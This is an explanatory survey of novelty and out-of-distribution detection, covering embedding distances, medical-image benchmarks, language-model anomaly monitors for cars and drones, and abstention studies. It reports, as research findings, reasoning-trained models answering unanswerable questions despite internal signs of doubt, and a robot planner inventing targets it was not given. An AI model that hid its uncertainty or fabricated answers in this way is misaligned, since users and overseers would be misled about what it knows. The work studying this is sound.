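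CLIP had the same weakness when it classified images with a final layer trained on its image embeddings instead of with class names. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it detected the 30 ImageNet classes with an AUROC of 68.0%, compared with 93.4% for a transformer of the same size trained on labels, although CLIP was more accurate.

They propose ignoring the final layer and measuring the nearest-neighbour distance in the frozen embeddings. On the same test, this raised AUROC to at least 99.95% for all the networks. These scores are suspiciously high and do not show that the networks recognised new classes. The detector may have separated blurred pictures from sharp ones, since CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged, while ImageNet photographs are sharp.

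The test with everyday objects as the known classes is more convincing because those photographs have a normal resolution. Using the nearest-neighbour distance raised MoCo v2 from 85.4% to 96.4% in this test but left the label-trained transformer at 98.6%. The method therefore seems to recover much of the performance lost through label-free pretraining, at least for novel classes that don't closely resemble the known ones.

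### Medical images

Most pretraining collections contain far fewer images of tissue samples and brain scans than of dogs and cars, so medical images show how detection works on subjects that were rare in pretraining. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks. One classifier looked for dividing cells in microscope images of tumours, another recognised instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and a third distinguished brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The networks were first pretrained on everyday photographs or videos.

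Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, used a general-purpose vision transformer without fine-tuning it. They repeated the tumour test and added a skin-lesion test in which the novel class was lesions of pigment-producing cells, such as moles and melanomas. They used a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales all embeddings to the same length. The table gives AUROC for near novelty from the two studies.

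| Known images | Network | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Fine-tuned | 55.9% | 63.2% |
| Tumour cells | Frozen | 48.9% | 83.8% |
| Surgical instruments | Fine-tuned | 50.2% | 76.5% |
| Brain MRI scans | Fine-tuned | 53.5% | 96.2% |
| Skin lesions | Frozen | 49.0% | 57.2% |

The softmax score was close to chance in every test, compared with 76.0% for near novelty on ImageNet in Shin and Kim's tests of a ResNet-50. With surgical instruments, for example, Gutbrod and colleagues found that the classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled a known image "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to unfamiliar robotic instruments. The classifier seemed to use "grasper" for any instrument that didn't clearly belong to another class.

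The Mahalanobis distance scored much higher on some medical tests than the 79.0% it reached on ImageNet with Shin and Kim's vision transformer, but the high scores may have little to do with recognising new content. The novel brain images include CT scans, which look quite different from MRI scans even of the same patients. Many of the novel tumour images come from other laboratories and scanners. Di Salvo and colleagues found that a change of scanner alone was easier to detect (92.6%) than their near-novel tumours (83.8%), so part of that 83.8% probably reflects differences in equipment.

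The best detector in Gutbrod and colleagues' study supports this reading. It combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers and averaged 96.1% on near novelty, although it learned its layer weights from examples of novel images. It detected canine tumours imaged on a different scanner almost perfectly, but did much worse when the new tumours came from the same laboratory and scanner as the known ones.

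The definition of novelty is also debatable here. The tumour classifier's categories are dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and neither. A dividing cell from another type of tumour is still a dividing cell, so a detector that accepts it isn't necessarily wrong. Gutbrod and colleagues count images from other tumour types as novel because they expect the classifier to be unreliable on them. That is a reasonable policy for a hospital, but it differs from the usual definition of a new class.

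The skin lesions are probably the fairest comparison with an unseen bird species, because the known and novel pictures come from one collection and show different diagnoses. No method did well on them. The best result, 59.2%, came from MaRS, the new detector of Di Salvo and colleagues. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct the embeddings of known images. If z is an embedding and ẑ its reconstruction, the score is

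$$s_{\text{MaRS}}(x)=-(z-\hat z)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\hat z)$$

where Σ is the covariance of the reconstruction errors on known images. This is the Mahalanobis distance applied to the errors, and it can help only if the embedding registers something unusual about the lesion. Thin coverage isn't the only possible cause of the poor result, since the known lesions were varied and there were only 1,535 training images.

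### Does specialised pretraining help?

If thin coverage is the problem, a model pretrained on medical data should do better. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested two CLIP-style models trained on medical images and text. They described the known images in short sentences, such as "a healthy brain MRI", and used the MCM score. They also averaged the scores from up to four layers, selecting the layers much as Meza De la Jara and colleagues did.

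Specialised pretraining worked for the brain scans, but only with the right layers. UniMedCLIP, one of the two models, separated CT from MRI scans with an AUROC of 55.2% using its last layer and 100% using the selected layers. On scans of the heart and abdomen, the last layer scored 8.6%, meaning that it usually rated them as more familiar than the brain scans it was supposed to accept. The selected layers scored 99.2%. Specialised training had evidently given the model the information it needed, but the standard way of using a CLIP model did not extract it.

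It did not work for the tumour cells. The best near-novelty AUROC with either model was 54.6%, even though at least one of the sentences named the known type of cancer. Di Salvo and colleagues reached 83.8% on the same benchmark with a general-purpose network. The gap is most likely due to the detector, since Di Salvo and colleagues compared each image with known images rather than with text. Islam and colleagues' detector also used known images, and it did far better with a medical CLIP model on a different set of tissue images.

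Nobody seems to have compared a general and a specialised network on these benchmarks with the same image-based detector. Di Salvo and colleagues left that comparison to future work. Rai and colleagues left out the surgical videos because neither of their models had been pretrained on surgical images and they considered any predictions unreliable.

There is less evidence from other kinds of images. De la Jara and colleagues' results for satellite images probably concern far novelty. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) reports a failure with simple line drawings, on which CLIP is weak. The paper's method groups unlabelled images and decides which groups are new classes. It put 50.9% of images from new classes into the right group on average across paintings, sketches and photographs, but only 24.2% when transferring from sketches to line drawings.

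### Removing a concept from pretraining

The same paper reports the closest thing to a direct test of overlap. The researchers trained one ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet and another on ImageNet without the classes that overlapped with the new ones. For the new class "desk chair", for example, they removed desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs. They then used each network to discover new classes in photographs of office objects. Accuracy on the new classes was 56.4% with the full pretraining and 55.8% without the overlapping classes. Pretraining on the overlapping classes therefore made almost no difference, and the second network's smaller training set could explain the gap.

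This is encouraging, but grouping a batch of images into new classes is a different task from deciding whether to reject a single image. An office chair and a stapler are also much easier to tell apart than two kinds of seal, so overlap could matter more for near novelty.

Other studies relate detection to the pretraining data without removing anything from it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tests whether CLIP detects novelty better when the known images resemble YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million images from its pretraining data, and finds no clear correlation. But YFCC-15M is a small part of CLIP's training data, and overall resemblance to a collection doesn't show how often a particular concept appears in it.

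*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on WIT, OpenAI's private collection, with those trained on LAION, a public one. At the same accuracy on known classes, the WIT models detected novelty better, and the source of the training data mattered more than the amount. This suggests that the coverage or quality of the data matters, but the two collections differ in too many ways to tell which.

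No published study seems to have removed a concept from pretraining, or varied how often it appears, and then measured how well a detector rejects it. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) offers a partial template. It trained CLIP models on datasets with different numbers of concepts, including two of equal size that covered 100 and 1,000 classes, but measured only classification.

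For detection, one could take sea lions as a known class and fur seals as a new one, then pretrain several networks of the same design. One network would learn from a full collection, others from versions with 1,000, 100 or no pictures of fur seals, and another from a version with no seals of any kind. Unrelated pictures would replace the missing ones, so that every network saw the same amount of data. People would have to check the images as well as the labels, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found many unlabelled objects in supposedly clean collections.

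The researchers would then freeze the networks, fit the same detectors to the same known images and measure how many fur seals each one missed. They would need to repeat this for dozens of pairs of classes, because one species could be a special case. An oracle like Li and colleagues' would show whether the features that separate the two animals had disappeared or only become harder for the detectors to use.

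If the miss rate rose steadily as fur seals became rarer in the pretraining data, good benchmark results would mostly reflect exposure to the test classes during pretraining, and would poorly predict performance on truly new ones. If it rose only when all seals were removed, pretraining on similar animals would be enough to keep the miss rate low. If it hardly rose even then, the network's features would be general enough to work for animals unlike any in its training data.

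## Does reasoning about a scene catch novelty that embeddings miss?

A scene can be new even when every object in it is familiar. One Tesla encountered a lorry carrying traffic lights that were switched off, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. In both cases the detectors arguably identified the objects correctly, and only the objects' relation to their surroundings was unusual.

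Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, use the term "semantic anomalies" for familiar objects in unfamiliar relations, such as a traffic light on a lorry. "Relational novelty" is a clearer name, because "semantic shift" already means a new class. A detector that checks each object against the known classes will miss these cases. An embedding of the whole picture may miss them too, because a traffic light on a lorry shares most of its features with one on a pole. Designers can't collect examples of every case in advance, since 1,000 kinds of object form about 500,000 pairs, and the objects in each pair can be related in many ways.

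### Describing the scene in words

Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor turns camera images into text for a language model. Twice a second, an object detector called OWL-ViT compares the image with a vocabulary of objects and short phrases about their surroundings, such as "near the road". The matches form a list describing the scene. The language model's prompt contains examples of common mistakes, followed by instructions to work through the list step by step and decide whether anything in it could cause unsafe or unexpected behaviour.

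They tested the monitor in a driving simulator with 50 anomalies: stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on lorries, and out-of-place objects such as an elephant in the next lane. Without a monitor, these anomalies made the car stop in dangerous places, such as the middle of an intersection. The table compares the monitor with the Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, two older methods applied to an object detector. SCOD estimates how unsure the detector is.

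| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model, given correct descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

At nearly the same false-alarm rate, the language model caught almost twice as many anomalies as the Mahalanobis distance. The gap was widest for billboards (94% against 31%). Most of the language model's errors came from OWL-ViT, which sometimes misidentified a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When given correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model caught every anomaly.

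The scoring makes the monitor look more usable than it is. It counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view, but counted every ordinary observation separately. At two observations per second, a 22% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every 2.3 seconds on average, and even 8% means one about every six seconds, and a car could not stop or hand over control that often.

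The vocabulary that Elhafsi and colleagues wrote for the object detector, OWL-ViT, also helped the monitor. It included the phrase "on a billboard", so the detector could report the relation that mattered. An unlisted relation would never have reached the language model.

The language model also cannot detect errors in its description of the scene. It caught 9% of the mistakes made by the car's object detector, with a false-alarm rate of 42%, which is worse than guessing. SCOD caught 80%, with a false-alarm rate of 46%. A car that had to handle both kinds of problem would need both monitors.

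In a second experiment, a robot arm put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. Some of the extra objects resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of the confusing objects and 16% of the harmless ones. An autoencoder, which flags images it reconstructs badly, flagged 51% and 24% respectively. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even without an extra object, often by reaching for an empty part of the table. Although the language model was fairly good at identifying objects that would confuse a person, its flags predicted the robot's failures poorly.

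### Comparing a description with past experience

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) divided the monitor into a fast stage and a slow one. The fast stage, which does no explicit reasoning, embeds a description of the current scene with a language model and compares it with stored embeddings from ordinary operation. In its simplest form, this is nearest-neighbour detection with cosine similarity in place of distance. For the reported results, they used the five closest past experiences and a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary observations. They tested this check on the same driving scenarios and compared it with models that judged each scene directly, either at once or after reasoning step by step.

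| Monitor | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings | Correct object list | 95% | 5% |
| MPNet embeddings | Correct object list | 69% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, step by step | Image | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-4V, at once | Image | 97% | 27% |
| GPT-3, step by step | OWL-ViT's object list | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-4, at once | OWL-ViT's object list | 74% | 19% |

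The table does not show that embeddings beat reasoning, because the text embeddings used correct object lists, while the language models that reasoned about text used OWL-ViT's lists, which contained mistakes. In the earlier study, a language model given correct lists caught every anomaly with 8% false alarms, about as good as the Mistral result.

However, the results suggest that detecting relational novelty doesn't always require reasoning. Once a description contains "stop sign" together with "on a billboard", a good text embedding can place it far from descriptions of ordinary stop signs. Much of the difficulty is in getting the relation into the description. The Mahalanobis distance on the object detector's own features caught only 40% of the anomalies, probably because the detector's training didn't require it to represent how objects relate.

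Describing a scene in words also removes much of the irrelevant detail that can cause false alarms. CLIP's false-alarm rate was 5% when the stored images included the same simulated routes, but it rose to 57% when they came only from other routes, because the check flagged unfamiliar scenery as well as unfamiliar situations. Li and colleagues found the same problem of irrelevant features in image classifiers.

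### Deciding whether an anomaly matters

Sinha and colleagues use step-by-step reasoning only after the fast stage raises an alarm. A language model decides whether the robot can carry on or should switch to one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field. In a test using text descriptions of air taxi flights, GPT-4 had to distinguish dangerous anomalies, such as a fighter jet, from harmless ones, such as a plane on a known flight path. Reasoning step by step, it responded to 89% of the dangerous anomalies and overreacted to 10% of the harmless ones. When it answered at once, those rates were 65% and 6%.

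Another test used a real drone that had to land on a red box. A keyboard on the ground, which the drone had never seen, triggered the fast stage, and the language model correctly let the landing continue. When another drone was already on the box, the language model sent the landing drone to a different site.

The drone can't just stop while it waits for the language model's answer. Its planner therefore computes a path to each fallback and requires all these paths to share their first K time steps, where K is the longest expected delay. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part, usually slowing down, so every fallback available at the time of the alarm is still possible when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone then reaches the chosen fallback within a fixed time, provided that the answer takes no longer than K and the drone moves as the planner's model predicts.

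In 500 simulated flights, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a fallback only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but on the real drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 almost 19.

Newer systems have cut this delay. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, compressed the weights of Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a vision-language model from Nvidia, and used a faster method of computing attention. The model then ran in about half a second, about 50 times faster than the unoptimised version. Recall (the share of anomalies caught) depended heavily on the compression format, and was only 10.6% with another format, NF4.

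The table shows how far a car moving at 100 km/h would travel during each delay. The first two rows include the time OWL-ViT takes to list the objects.

| Check | Delay | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet embedding | 0.05 s | 1.5 m |
| Mistral embedding | 0.35 s | 10 m |
| Compressed Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 3.1 s | 86 m |
| GPT-4, step by step | 18.9 s | 524 m |

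Half a second is short enough to help a driver or an emergency-braking system in many situations. The Mistral embedding is not much faster, so the case for a separate fast stage now depends more on computing power and false alarms than on delay. With a small embedding model such as MPNet, the fast stage is still clearly faster.

### Judging the action as well as the scene

How unusual a scene looks doesn't determine how urgently a car must respond. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) therefore tests whether the car is doing the right thing. A vision-language model receives a video that stops before the outcome and predicts what the car should do. The monitor then compares that prediction with the car's actual movement.

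On 235 generated clips, this method caught 77.3% of the 110 inappropriate actions, compared with 53.6% for a model that judged the video in one step. It also raised false alarms on 12.0% of the 125 normal clips, compared with 7.2%. These rates amount to 26 more anomalies caught and six more needless stops. Generated video is easier to control than real traffic, but the comparison is useful because it isolates whether the car's action is appropriate, which a novelty score doesn't measure. The same scene can be safe or dangerous depending on what the car does, so a score based on the scene alone can't separate the two cases.

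Another way to reduce the reasoning needed at detection time is to do it in advance. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) uses structured reasoning to label driving images, has people check the labels, then trains a small vision-language model to detect anomalies in a single step. The paper reports that structured reasoning is considerably more reliable than an open-ended prompt.

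A test of robot planners is more discouraging. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some are impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, and others are ambiguous, such as moving "the wooden block" when there are several. To decline them, a planner must compare the instruction with the scene, much as a car must compare a stop sign with the billboard around it.

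The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification 39.0% of the time. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, did so 16.5% of the time. Across the six models, the rate was 41.3% when the requested object was missing but 2.6% when several objects matched the description. GPT-5.4 most often failed by arbitrarily picking one possible target, and in 430 cases it invented a target. Giving models in the GPT-5.4 family more time to reason made them decline less often.

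A prompt that explicitly allowed declining, combined with examples, raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% for the Gemini robot model and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. So the models could often recognise the problem but did not treat it as a reason to stop. These figures don't measure how often the new prompt would make a robot refuse reasonable requests, because every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention and a robot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

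### Similar images and missing answers

Reasoning models might also help with near-OOD images. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a multimodal language model a typical picture of each known class and ask it to name things that look similar. In one example, it lists a grey wolf, a black stone and a red panda for a husky. Their method, MM-OOD, adds these names to the list that CLIP compares with each new image. The multimodal model runs only before the detector is in use, so it never evaluates the new images.

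With ten known ImageNet classes and 20 similar novel ones, MM-OOD missed 3.8% of novel images, compared with 5.7% for MCM, which uses only the known names. CLIP with the correct names of the novel classes missed 0.2%. Reasoning about likely look-alikes therefore helps, but it closes only about a third of the gap between MCM and CLIP with the correct names. The result may not extend to larger tasks. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes known, the MM-OOD paper reports results only for far novelty, and its best average miss rate was 57.3%, higher than the 42.7% Ming and colleagues had reported for MCM on the same kinds of novel images.

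A more direct test is to give a multimodal model a question with no valid answer. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this with multiple-choice questions about pictures. It removes the correct option, replaces all the options with unrelated ones, or pairs the question with the wrong picture. Removing only the correct option resembles near novelty because the remaining options still suit the question, while unrelated options are more like far novelty.

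To succeed, a model had to answer the original question correctly and decline the altered version. A response counted only if the model was right with the options in every rotated order. GPT-4V answered 80.0% of the original questions correctly but succeeded on only 49.0% of the pairs in which the altered version lacked the correct option. When the altered version had unrelated options instead, the figures were 75.8% and 61.2%. LLaVA-1.5, a smaller open model, answered 74.4% of the originals correctly and succeeded on 0.6% of the pairs with a missing answer.

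Adding a "none of the above" option did not reliably help. It raised LLaVA-1.5's score to 38.8% but lowered the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 53.2% to 29.9%. In a later version of the paper, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection helped models whose main weakness was language rather than vision. This fits the driving results, where reasoning worked well on correct descriptions but couldn't fix faulty ones.

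Much newer models still have trouble with missing answers, at least in text. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight models on 194 questions from Arctic research. Each question had an option to abstain, and in half of the trials a wrong answer replaced the right one. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5.05 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra had one of the largest increases, 11.1 points, but it already abstained 63.0% of the time when the right answer was available. Two other ChatGPT models almost never abstained when it was available.

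A high abstention rate can therefore reflect general caution more than an ability to detect that the answer is missing. The test may be a little unfair, because a model that has not learned an obscure finding about the Arctic should abstain even when the right answer is listed. Still, the small average increase is poor evidence that these models can detect a missing answer.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

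*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests more broadly whether language models decline questions they can't properly answer. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer, while others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose, but doesn't say how much the dog weighs.

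Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made abstention worse by an average of 24%. This comparison used two reasoning models and the ordinary models they were built from, so differences in architecture or pretraining can't explain the drop. Abstention got worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy further but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

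The reasoning often contained signs of doubt that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from models' internal states, which carry information about whether a problem is solvable even when the model answers it anyway. In these cases, the model partly detects that something is wrong but fails to stop.

The likely cause is training that rewards correct answers, which is largely how models learn to reason. This training favors guessing over answering "I don't know", because only a guess can be correct. Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence for this in Tülu, a family of models with public versions from each stage of training. Its models abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

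Later results mostly agree. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds that reasoning models are worse at abstaining than their ordinary versions, and that they reason for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. However, *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) finds that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are more sensitive to faulty mathematics problems than general models. Even when they detect a fault, they often continue with very long responses that never reach a conclusion.

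Changing the reward can fix much of this. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c in between for falling back, which can mean abstaining or handing over the task. A model that would succeed with probability p earns p on average by trying, so falling back is better whenever p is less than c. In ordinary training c is zero, so guessing is better than falling back whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

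Simply adding this reward was unreliable, because some models learned to fall back every time and then stopped improving. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of an error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the model can't settle into always falling back. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and reduced successes by only 3.1 percentage points.

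If the original model always gave an answer, it was right about 21% of the time, and the cautious model would attempt roughly a quarter of the problems and get about two-thirds of those right. This is good evidence that reasoning training doesn't have to damage abstention. But a model could learn to recognise that a problem is too hard without learning to recognise that a situation is new.

### When reasoning adds detection

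Reasoning can detect something new when the evidence is a relation or mismatch that the fast score doesn't represent, such as a car whose movement doesn't suit the scene. To catch such cases, reasoning must run on inputs that the fast score would accept. In Sinha and colleagues' design, the language model examines only scenes that the embedding check has already flagged, so it can explain an alarm, dismiss it or choose a response, but it can't recover an anomaly that the embeddings missed.

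Dismissing alarms is still valuable. Suppose all 100 novel inputs in the earlier example of 10,000 are dangerous. At the rates for the Mistral embeddings, the fast stage catches 95 of them and raises 495 false alarms. If GPT-4 then classifies these 590 cases as accurately as it did the air-taxi anomalies, it keeps about 85 of the correct alarms and 50 of the false ones. The share of stops that are warranted rises from 16% to 63%, but the system misses ten more dangers. The rates come from different simulations, so this is only a rough illustration.

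If the language model ran on every input at GPT-4V's rates, it would catch 89 of the 100 novel inputs and cause 990 needless stops. Adejumo and colleagues' newer monitor, with a 12% false-alarm rate, would cause almost 1,200. Either would also add the delay of reasoning to all 10,000 inputs, while the two-stage system adds it to only 590. On these figures, reasoning is currently more useful for filtering alarms than for raising them, except where designers have good reason to expect dangers that the embedding can't represent.

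## Do broad representations answer the objection or concede it?

The objection to "notice novelty and stop" is that a system may need understanding to notice the novelties that matter. Broadly pretrained models now detect many near-distribution novelties without knowing the task. This may show that detection needs far less than understanding, which would answer the objection. But pretraining may already have given the models some of the understanding that designers hoped to do without, in which case the objection stands.

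### The objection in full

Much of the objection comes from Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, computer scientists who study how machines can represent knowledge and reason with it. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), they define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge, gained from experience, to achieve ordinary practical goals. They argue that a system in the real world must cope with many events that nobody anticipated, and that current systems have no common sense to fall back on in situations outside their expertise.

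Levesque explains why more testing may not solve this in a book excerpt in Nautilus, *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017). He imagines a trillion numbers, nearly all of them small, whose average is 100,000 because 1,000 of them are around 100 trillion. Someone who draws a billion numbers at random has about a 37% chance of missing all the huge ones, and would then put the average at about 10,000. A fleet of test cars could likewise drive for years without meeting the rare events that cause most of the harm.

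Applied to novelty detection, the objection has six steps:

1. A system in the real world will meet situations that its designers did not foresee.
2. Designers cannot list or test all of these situations in advance, because some are extremely rare.
3. Nearly every situation is new in some way, and most of the differences are harmless.
4. A system that stops for every difference is useless, so it must pick out the differences that matter.
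5. Picking out the differences that matter requires understanding the situation.
6. A system that reliably stops when it should therefore already has the understanding that stopping was supposed to make unnecessary.

In the TechTarget interview *How common is commonsense AI?*, Brachman illustrates how common harmless novelty is. Drivers see things almost every day that they have never seen before. In an example from Levesque, a squirrel comes to the side of the road holding a thimble. Most people will never see this, but a driver who did would know at once that it was harmless and keep going.

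Brachman and Levesque don't discuss novelty detectors, so the last three steps extend their argument. They may not accept that picking out what matters requires understanding. In their account, people follow routines until something unusual happens, and only then use common sense to explain the event or choose what to do. Noticing the event therefore comes before common sense, and they say that earlier work on AI has not addressed how a system would know when to switch from routine to common sense.

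They also hold that no system presented as autonomous should be deployed without common sense. A system that stops and asks a person is not fully autonomous, so it might be exempt from this rule, but only if it stops at the right times.

### Three things that "understanding" may mean

The claim that detection requires understanding could mean at least three things:

- *Encoding the distinctions that matter.* The system represents an unfamiliar cat differently from a familiar cushion, whether or not it knows what a cat is.
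- *Knowing what a novelty implies.* The system can tell that a squirrel with a thimble is harmless and that a burning landing pad is not.
- *Knowing what to do about it.* The system can choose a response that suits the situation.

The last of these matters because stopping is sometimes the wrong response. Penguin Random House's summary of Brachman and Levesque's book *Machines like Us* describes a self-driving car that stops at a traffic light stuck on red and stays there indefinitely.

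In a review of the book, the computer scientist Henry Kautz says the right response depends on the cause. If the light is broken, the driver can turn round and cross at the next intersection. If it is the Fourth of July and a marching band is approaching, the street is probably closed for a parade, and the driver needs to go around it or choose a different shop. Kautz thinks the book's reasoning method is inadequate, because any surprise has unlimited possible explanations and a system needs probabilities to choose among them. If Kautz is right, a system needs much more than a list of facts about traffic lights to respond well.

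The objection is strongest if understanding inputs means encoding the differences between them, since no detector can separate inputs that its representation encodes identically. It is weaker if understanding means knowing what an input implies or how to respond to it. A detector can flag a keyboard on a drone's landing site without encoding the fact that keyboards are harmless. Its usefulness depends on how often it flags harmless objects like this.

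### The case that the objection is answered

A detector only needs to place a new object far enough from familiar ones, and the distinctions encoded in its representation are enough for that. It doesn't need to identify the object, judge whether it is dangerous or work out how to deal with it. No source seems to make this whole argument, but published experiments support each part of it.

Generic pretraining can supply the distinctions without knowledge of the task. Barkley and colleagues detected near-distribution novelty with frozen networks and no labels. Their ReSCOPED detector has one important setting, the noise level. They chose it using a single pair of image datasets and kept it for every other test, including those on language.

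A simple distance can then be enough. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the Mahalanobis distance on the largest DINOv3 network tested reached an AUROC of 97.0%. The listed scores for eleven earlier detectors built on generative models range from 47.7% to 83.0% on this pair, with all but one below 62%. Some of those detectors run a network hundreds or thousands of times per image, while the Mahalanobis detector runs its network once.

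The knowledge can also be in a separate monitor instead of the system that acts, and the monitor can contain far more knowledge about the world than the robot it guards. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an air taxi that correctly predicts, with high confidence, that it is able to land on a building, although the building is on fire. A monitor that checked only whether the landing software was working would find nothing wrong. A general model has been trained on text about fires, even if nobody mentioned them when designing the landing software. The embedding model in the fast stage of their system can be small, with about 120 million parameters, and it runs 20 times a second on a computer that fits on a robot.

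*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, compares external monitors with internal ones, which read the robot's own internal features. Internal monitors can signal a failure before it becomes visible, but engineers must refit them for each robot policy (the learned program that chooses its actions). External monitors work across policies, in some cases by prompting a leading vision-language model to predict whether the robot will finish its task in time.

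Some useful monitoring needs hardly any knowledge of the world. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which needs only recordings of successful runs and a description of the task. One part of Sentinel checks whether a robot's planned actions stay consistent from one moment to the next, because erratic plans often precede a failure. Another part shows video of the robot to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress, which catches a robot that plans consistently but does nothing. Neither part has to identify what is new. But a robot that is vacuuming a cat can have consistent plans and appear to be making progress, at least at first.

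Robotics has long separated the ability to act from the means of keeping those actions safe. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, want to bring this separation to conversational systems. In their design, one model proposes what to say, and an observer model checks the proposal against written constraints and blocks or redirects it if necessary. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They don't claim formal guarantees, partly because social norms are hard to turn into rules.

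Their design helps less with unforeseen situations. A supervisor can enforce "don't touch the stove" without being cleverer than the robot, but only because someone anticipated that danger. For a danger nobody anticipated, the monitor needs another way to recognise that something is wrong. Sinha and colleagues use a broadly pretrained model for this.

### The case that the objection is conceded

The same experiments can be interpreted differently if encoding distinctions is itself a large part of understanding. Someone who couldn't tell a cat from a cushion would lack something most people would call understanding, and pretraining on a billion images supplies it. Moving this knowledge into a separate monitor means the robot can do without it, but the system as a whole still needs it.

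Much of the improvement in detection has come as models learned more about the world. Even Li and colleagues, who are sceptical of current detectors, agree that extensive pretraining over many classes generally helps. Giving CLIP the names of the novel classes greatly improved its detection on one test, so its performance there depended heavily on knowing what the novelty might be. Every detector did little better than chance on unfamiliar skin lesions, which are rare in most pretraining data.

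There is also a theoretical reason to expect this, since the odds that an input is novel depend on the distributions of both novel and familiar inputs, and a detector is trained only on familiar ones. Li and colleagues recommend methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. They doubt that examples of novel inputs can supply the missing information in a field like autonomous driving, where the novel inputs are different each time.

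This bears fairly directly on the objection, though Li and colleagues don't make the connection. A broad representation gives a lot of weight to differences that were common or useful in its training data, so a distance in that representation contains an implicit guess about how novel inputs will differ. If the guess is good, it is because the model has learned a lot about what the world contains.

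Sinha and colleagues come close to saying the same about their slow stage, in which a language model decides whether an anomaly matters. They credit the model's judgement to pretraining on internet-scale data, which lets it reason with the kind of common sense a human operator might. Their system therefore relies on common sense to judge implications rather than replacing it.

### How each reading handles the other's evidence

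The result with added names supports the conceding reading less than it appears to. The detector used the names to select among differences that CLIP's representation already contained. Barkley and colleagues later did about as well on the same pair of datasets without any names. A supporter of the conceding reading can reply that the novel classes were everyday animals and vehicles, which DINOv3's huge pretraining collection almost certainly includes.

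Some evidence suggests that a model doesn't need prior exposure to a particular class to detect it as new. ImageNet-21k pretraining improved Mahalanobis detection on NINCO even for classes that ImageNet-21k leaves out, and removing overlapping classes from pretraining hardly affected the discovery of new classes in office photographs. But the models in both cases had probably seen similar classes, so the results suggest that a model can detect a class it has never seen, though perhaps only if it has seen many related ones.

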